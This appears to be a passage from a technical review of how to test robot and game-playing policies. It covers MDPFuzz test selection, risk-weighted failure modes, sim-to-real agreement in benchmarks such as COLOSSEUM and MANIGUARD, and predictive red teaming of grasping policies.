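Tests that one policy fails can be much easier for others. Betten and colleagues collected failed tests with MDPFuzz, a program that repeatedly mutates game states to make a single policy fail. They kept only the tests that some other policy could solve and ran 20 evaluation policies on them. On average, these policies failed 88% of the tests in Space Invaders but only 24% in Breakout. Choosing tests by their difficulty for 15 policies raised the average failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

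To test diversity, Betten and colleagues compared an archive with the 2,500 most difficult tests. The archive groups tests into cells by two descriptors: how much the game states differ between policies that start from the same test, and how confident the policies are in their first choice of action. It keeps the most difficult test in each cell. For both sets, they counted the distinct game states that the evaluation policies reached per test.

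| Game | 2,500 most difficult tests | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

When run on policies that had no part in choosing the tests, the archive's tests led to more varied states in three of the four games. This may be partly because its tests are easier. A policy that loses at once reaches few states, and choosing the most difficult tests favours quick losses. In Space Invaders, the most difficult tests led to only 2.3 states each across 20 policies, so most of those games probably ended almost immediately.

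A second comparison is more relevant to whether the failures differ. In Asterix, one evaluation policy accounted for 91% of passes on the most difficult tests, so the suite mostly separated that policy from the rest. With the archive's tests, passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. Different policies therefore solved different tests, which suggests that the tests are difficult in different ways. However, Betten and colleagues did not group the failures into modes, so the number of distinct weaknesses is unknown.

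The result may not carry over to VLAs, because all the policies for a game came from the same training algorithm and differed mainly by chance. The method would also use up a robot test budget quickly, since running 1,000 candidate scenes on 15 policies would take about 112 hours at VLATest's 27 seconds per rollout. Betten and colleagues found that each added policy raised the suite's difficulty by less than the one before, so a smaller group might be enough. A developer would probably gain more by including policies trained on different data, because policies with the same training data may fail in the same ways.

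## Physical trials and the importance of the failures found

A failure found in simulation is useful to a developer if the policy would also fail on a physical robot and that failure would do some harm. A generator can find many failure modes even if few of them meet either condition.

### Exposure and severity

Exposure is how often a situation arises in use, and severity is the harm or loss that follows when the policy fails in it. Both are well established in the testing of self-driving cars. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews them together with coverage and criticality. Its definitions also suit robot arms, but its estimates do not, because the review covers only road vehicles.

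ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, divides exposure into classes a factor of ten apart. The highest class contains situations that arise on almost every drive. Researchers with enough recorded driving can instead estimate how many times per hour a car meets a given type of situation. An equivalent measure for a household robot would be how many times per 1,000 tasks a person reaches across the table while the arm is moving.

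Criticality is how close a situation comes to an accident, measured for example by the time left before a collision. Severity is how bad the consequences would be if the accident happened. A robot arm that swings a sponge towards someone's face creates a critical situation with mild consequences, so a test generator that searches for near-collisions may not find the situations that could cause serious harm.

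A low coverage score can be harmless if the missing situations rarely arise. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel. They suggest weighting the evidence for a vehicle's safety by exposure, meaning how often each situation arises.

### A risk-weighted share of failure modes

Suppose the situation behind failure mode i arises eᵢ times per 1,000 tasks, the policy fails in it with probability pᵢ, and each failure has severity sᵢ. The risk from that mode is

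rᵢ = eᵢ · pᵢ · sᵢ

and the risk-weighted share of a suite is

(Σ rᵢ over the modes found) / (Σ rᵢ over all known modes)

In this invented example, suite D finds three of a kitchen robot's four known failure modes and suite E finds only one.

| Failure mode | Situations per 1,000 tasks | Chance of failure | Severity | Risk | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a sponge | 200 | 10% | 1 | 20 | D |
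| Puts a cup on the wrong shelf | 100 | 20% | 1 | 20 | D |
| Breaks a glass | 20 | 20% | 10 | 40 | D |
| Hits a person's hand | 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | E |

D finds 75% of the modes but only 29% of the risk (80 of 280), while E finds 25% of the modes and 71% of the risk. The ranking by risk depends on how much worse the tester rates an injured hand than a dropped sponge. If the rating is 100 times worse instead of 1,000, D finds 80% of the risk and E finds 20%. Testers should therefore publish their weights, and they may prefer to report dangerous failures separately from minor ones such as misplaced cups.

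The denominator contains only known failure modes, so a share of 100% can fall when someone discovers another. To compare generators, a tester could pool the modes that each one found.

A suite drawn from realistic use would account for exposure automatically, because common situations would appear more often. But this robot hits a hand only once in 5,000 tasks, so 200 realistic rollouts would miss the problem 96% of the time. The generator therefore has to include people near the arm far more often than they appear in use, and the tester then has to correct for this with an exposure estimate.

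Logs of ordinary operation could provide that estimate, even if nothing went wrong. Estimating the rate of rare accidents takes much more data. After n independent tasks without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 accident-free tasks to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Severity estimates would need records of injuries, breakages and repair costs. For cars, de Gelder and colleagues recommend continued monitoring after release, partly to check the exposure estimates behind the safety argument.

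### How current suites treat harm

VLATest, FATE-VLA, Q-DEG and Q-DIG count failed tasks or failure rates without weighting them by harm. A dropped sponge and a dangerous collision each count as one failure if the task isn't completed. If the robot hits something and then completes the task, the rollout counts as a success. Yang and colleagues proposed a list of failure modes for sim-to-real evaluation that separates missed grasps from dropped objects but doesn't weight either. The parking experiment of Sorokin and colleagues came closer to measuring severity, because a car failed only if it was both near the pedestrian and moving too fast.

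*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) scores safety separately from task success. Each of its 200 household tasks has written safety rules, such as a ban on spilling or a required order of steps, and a program checks them throughout each rollout. Between 6% and 21% of successful rollouts broke a rule, and two policies with nearly the same task success differed by six percentage points in this rate.

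Some policies looked safe because they did very little. Policies without extra training on these tasks followed the rules in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but when they engaged with the task, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A fair comparison of policies therefore has to count how often each one reaches a situation where it could do harm.

Peng and colleagues classify each rollout as safe or unsafe, so a spill and a collision count the same. But their program records which rule the policy broke, so a tester could weight the failures by severity afterwards. They describe another benchmark, OopsieVerse, as assessing safety from simulated damage, which is closer to measuring severity.

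### Agreement on average success

Researchers usually check a simulator by correlating simulated success rates with real ones across policies or tasks. The correlations are often very high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking, using results from 752 tasks on physical robots. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs the robot's workspace in simulation, reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, although success rates in simulation were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones.

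Even a high correlation is uncertain when it is based on few tasks. *FabricBench* (2026) compares simulated and real results for π0.5 on six fabric tasks, with 50 simulated and 20 real trials per task. The rank correlation is 0.94, but its 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.99. The interval treats the six tasks as fixed, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about other fabric tasks.

A precise correlation between simulated and physical success rates still wouldn't show that policies fail in the same cells. In the sixteen-cell example, the policy fails in six cells in simulation. Suppose it fails in six of the other ten on a physical robot. Its success rate is 62.5% in both settings, yet none of the simulated failures occurs on the robot. If the same happened with other policies, the success rates could correlate perfectly even though the simulation predicted none of the robot's failures correctly.

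Pairing episodes can reveal such disagreement. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) uses the same type of desktop arm as Yu and Qiu and runs matched episodes in simulation and on hardware. The outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs. The policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only on the robot in 10. Many of the failures missed in simulation involved a plastic bin that was much lighter than its simulated copy and so easier to push away. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones.

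The agreement rates also look better than they are, because two mostly successful sets of rollouts often agree by chance. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 70% on hardware, the outcomes will match in 66% of pairs even if they are unrelated.

*X2Real* (2026) contains examples of both false alarms and misleading agreement. Its policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation, so a simulated suite would have reported a failure that is much less common on the robot. On another task, the policy succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 100% on hardware, "but in different ways". The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for general manipulation and fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included.

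Yang and colleagues suggest comparing motions as well as success rates, using a statistical distance between simulated and real trajectories. This should detect cases where the robot succeeds in both simulation and reality but moves differently. Applying the same comparison only to failed rollouts would also help show whether the robot fails in the same way in both settings.

### Agreement for each kind of change

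In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to compare simulation and hardware factor by factor. Their benchmark varies 14 factors over 20 simulated tasks. They recreated four of the tasks on a Franka arm with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects, and ran ten episodes three times for each test condition.

They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of success rates that a straight-line fit to the other explains. R² averaged 0.61 overall. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors, including light colour, table colour and distractors, but only about 0.5 for the colour of the handled object, the table's texture and the camera pose.

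These figures are weak evidence that simulated failures recur on hardware. Pumacay and colleagues trained one policy on real demonstrations and another in simulation, so no single policy ran in both settings. They also calculated R² for each factor from success rates across tasks. If inserting a peg is harder than sliding a block in both settings, R² can be high even if the factor affects performance differently in each.

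The hardware results show that factors can differ greatly in their effect on success. Changing the handled object's colour reduced success by 82.6%, while changing its size slightly increased it, yet a coverage score gives both factors the same weight.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five VLAs on nine tasks in three simulators and on a physical arm. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts under four kinds of change: image conditions (such as blur and lighting), object layout, instruction wording, and unseen objects.

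The simulators' rankings of the policies matched the hardware rankings better for some kinds of change than for others. In VLA-Arena, the rank correlation with hardware was 0 for changes to image conditions and 1 for changes to wording. In REALM, it ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. These values are rough, because a random ordering of five policies gives a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, and each policy had only five real rollouts per task and kind of change.

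The researchers then compared how much damage each change did. They rescaled each policy's results so that the least damaging change scored 0 and the most damaging scored 1, then averaged these scores across the policies.

| Setting | Image conditions | Layout | Wording | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
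| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

Unseen objects lowered every policy's performance the most on the physical arm, whereas layout changes did so in VLA-Arena. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would probably have started by collecting demonstrations with new layouts, even though unseen objects were the larger problem. REALM ranked all four changes in the same order as the physical trials.

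Even REALM compares only success rates, so its agreement between simulation and hardware doesn't show that a policy fails the same way in both. A policy could drop unseen objects in simulation and reach for the wrong ones on hardware, yet have the same success rate.

Peng and colleagues applied the same written rules for safety violations to a physical Franka arm, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones. They report partial agreement between the two settings and consider simulation a useful but imperfect guide to safety problems on real robots.

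### Predicting damage from embedding distance

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which changes would harm a policy's performance without running the robot under them. They took camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and used an image-editing model to change one factor, such as the table's colour. A vision-language model chose the best of four edits, or rejected them all if none matched the request.

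The policy turns each edited image into an embedding. Majumdar and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance from that embedding to the nearest few embeddings of training images. This is a version of D(x), the distance from the training data, measured in the policy's embedding space.

They called an image anomalous if its distance exceeded a threshold. Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time, so they set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. For each changed factor, the prediction is then

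predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

More than 500 hardware trials tested the predictions on two non-VLA grasping policies, each run at least 20 times under each of twelve changes. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.8 for one policy, with an average error of 10 percentage points, and 0.7 for the other, with an average error of 19 points.

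Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter more. An image-based diversity score could easily have ranked the person higher, because the person changes more of the picture.

With 20 trials per change, even perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates by up to 9 points on average, so an average error of 10 points is about as good as this experiment could show. An error of 19 points is about twice what chance alone would produce, although Majumdar and colleagues also describe it as roughly within the noise. They used different numbers of neighbours and training images for the two policies, and the accuracy for one policy depended on these settings. A tester with a new policy and no hardware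 results wouldn't know which settings to choose.

The method cannot detect changes that are invisible in the image, such as an increase in an object's weight. Edited images can also be unrealistic, because the editing model leaves shadows unchanged when it alters the light and may draw a new object differently in each camera view. Using real photographs did not reduce the errors (20 and 21 points), though there were only about 20 photographs per change, compared with 100 edited images.

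Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted performance: blue light, a blue table background and a different table height. Retraining on these demonstrations raised the policy's success under those changes two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold under other light and background colours for which they had collected no data. Several of these changes may therefore expose the same weakness. If so, a tester who counted each colour as a separate failure mode would overstate the number of failure modes.

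### Q-DEG on a physical arm

Zhao and colleagues used a Kinova arm to test whether training on Q-DEG's simulated scenes helps a physical robot. The robot had to grasp a bowl in the centre of the table or a bowl next to a plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. Q-DEG, failure-only search and the randomised generator then each had 832 simulated rollouts to find training scenes. The policy without generated scenes got the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

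Each of the four resulting policies had 20 real trials per task, or 160 trials in total. Zhao and colleagues alternated between policies so that a change in the laboratory wouldn't affect only one of them. They report that the Q-DEG policy did best. The other policies often moved the gripper to the same wrong place, such as an empty area beside the bowl, which suggests they had learned fixed positions from their training scenes.

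Twenty trials per policy can detect only large differences. If one policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 30% to 70%. Another policy would need at least 17 successes in 20 trials to be significantly better under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The trials also can't separate the effect of a generator from chance differences between training runs. Doing that would require retraining several policies per generator.

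A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the correct bowl. The robot didn't have to lift the bowl, so the success rate doesn't reflect slips or drops. The experiment also doesn't show whether the policy fails in the same scenes on hardware.

To find out, a tester could use the arm to recreate 30 scenes where the original policy failed in simulation and 30 where it succeeded, then run that policy ten times in each. Someone who doesn't know the simulated results should label the failures and rate how much harm each would have done. The 600 trials would take about ten hours of robot time at the 2,331-trial study's rate of about one trial per minute.
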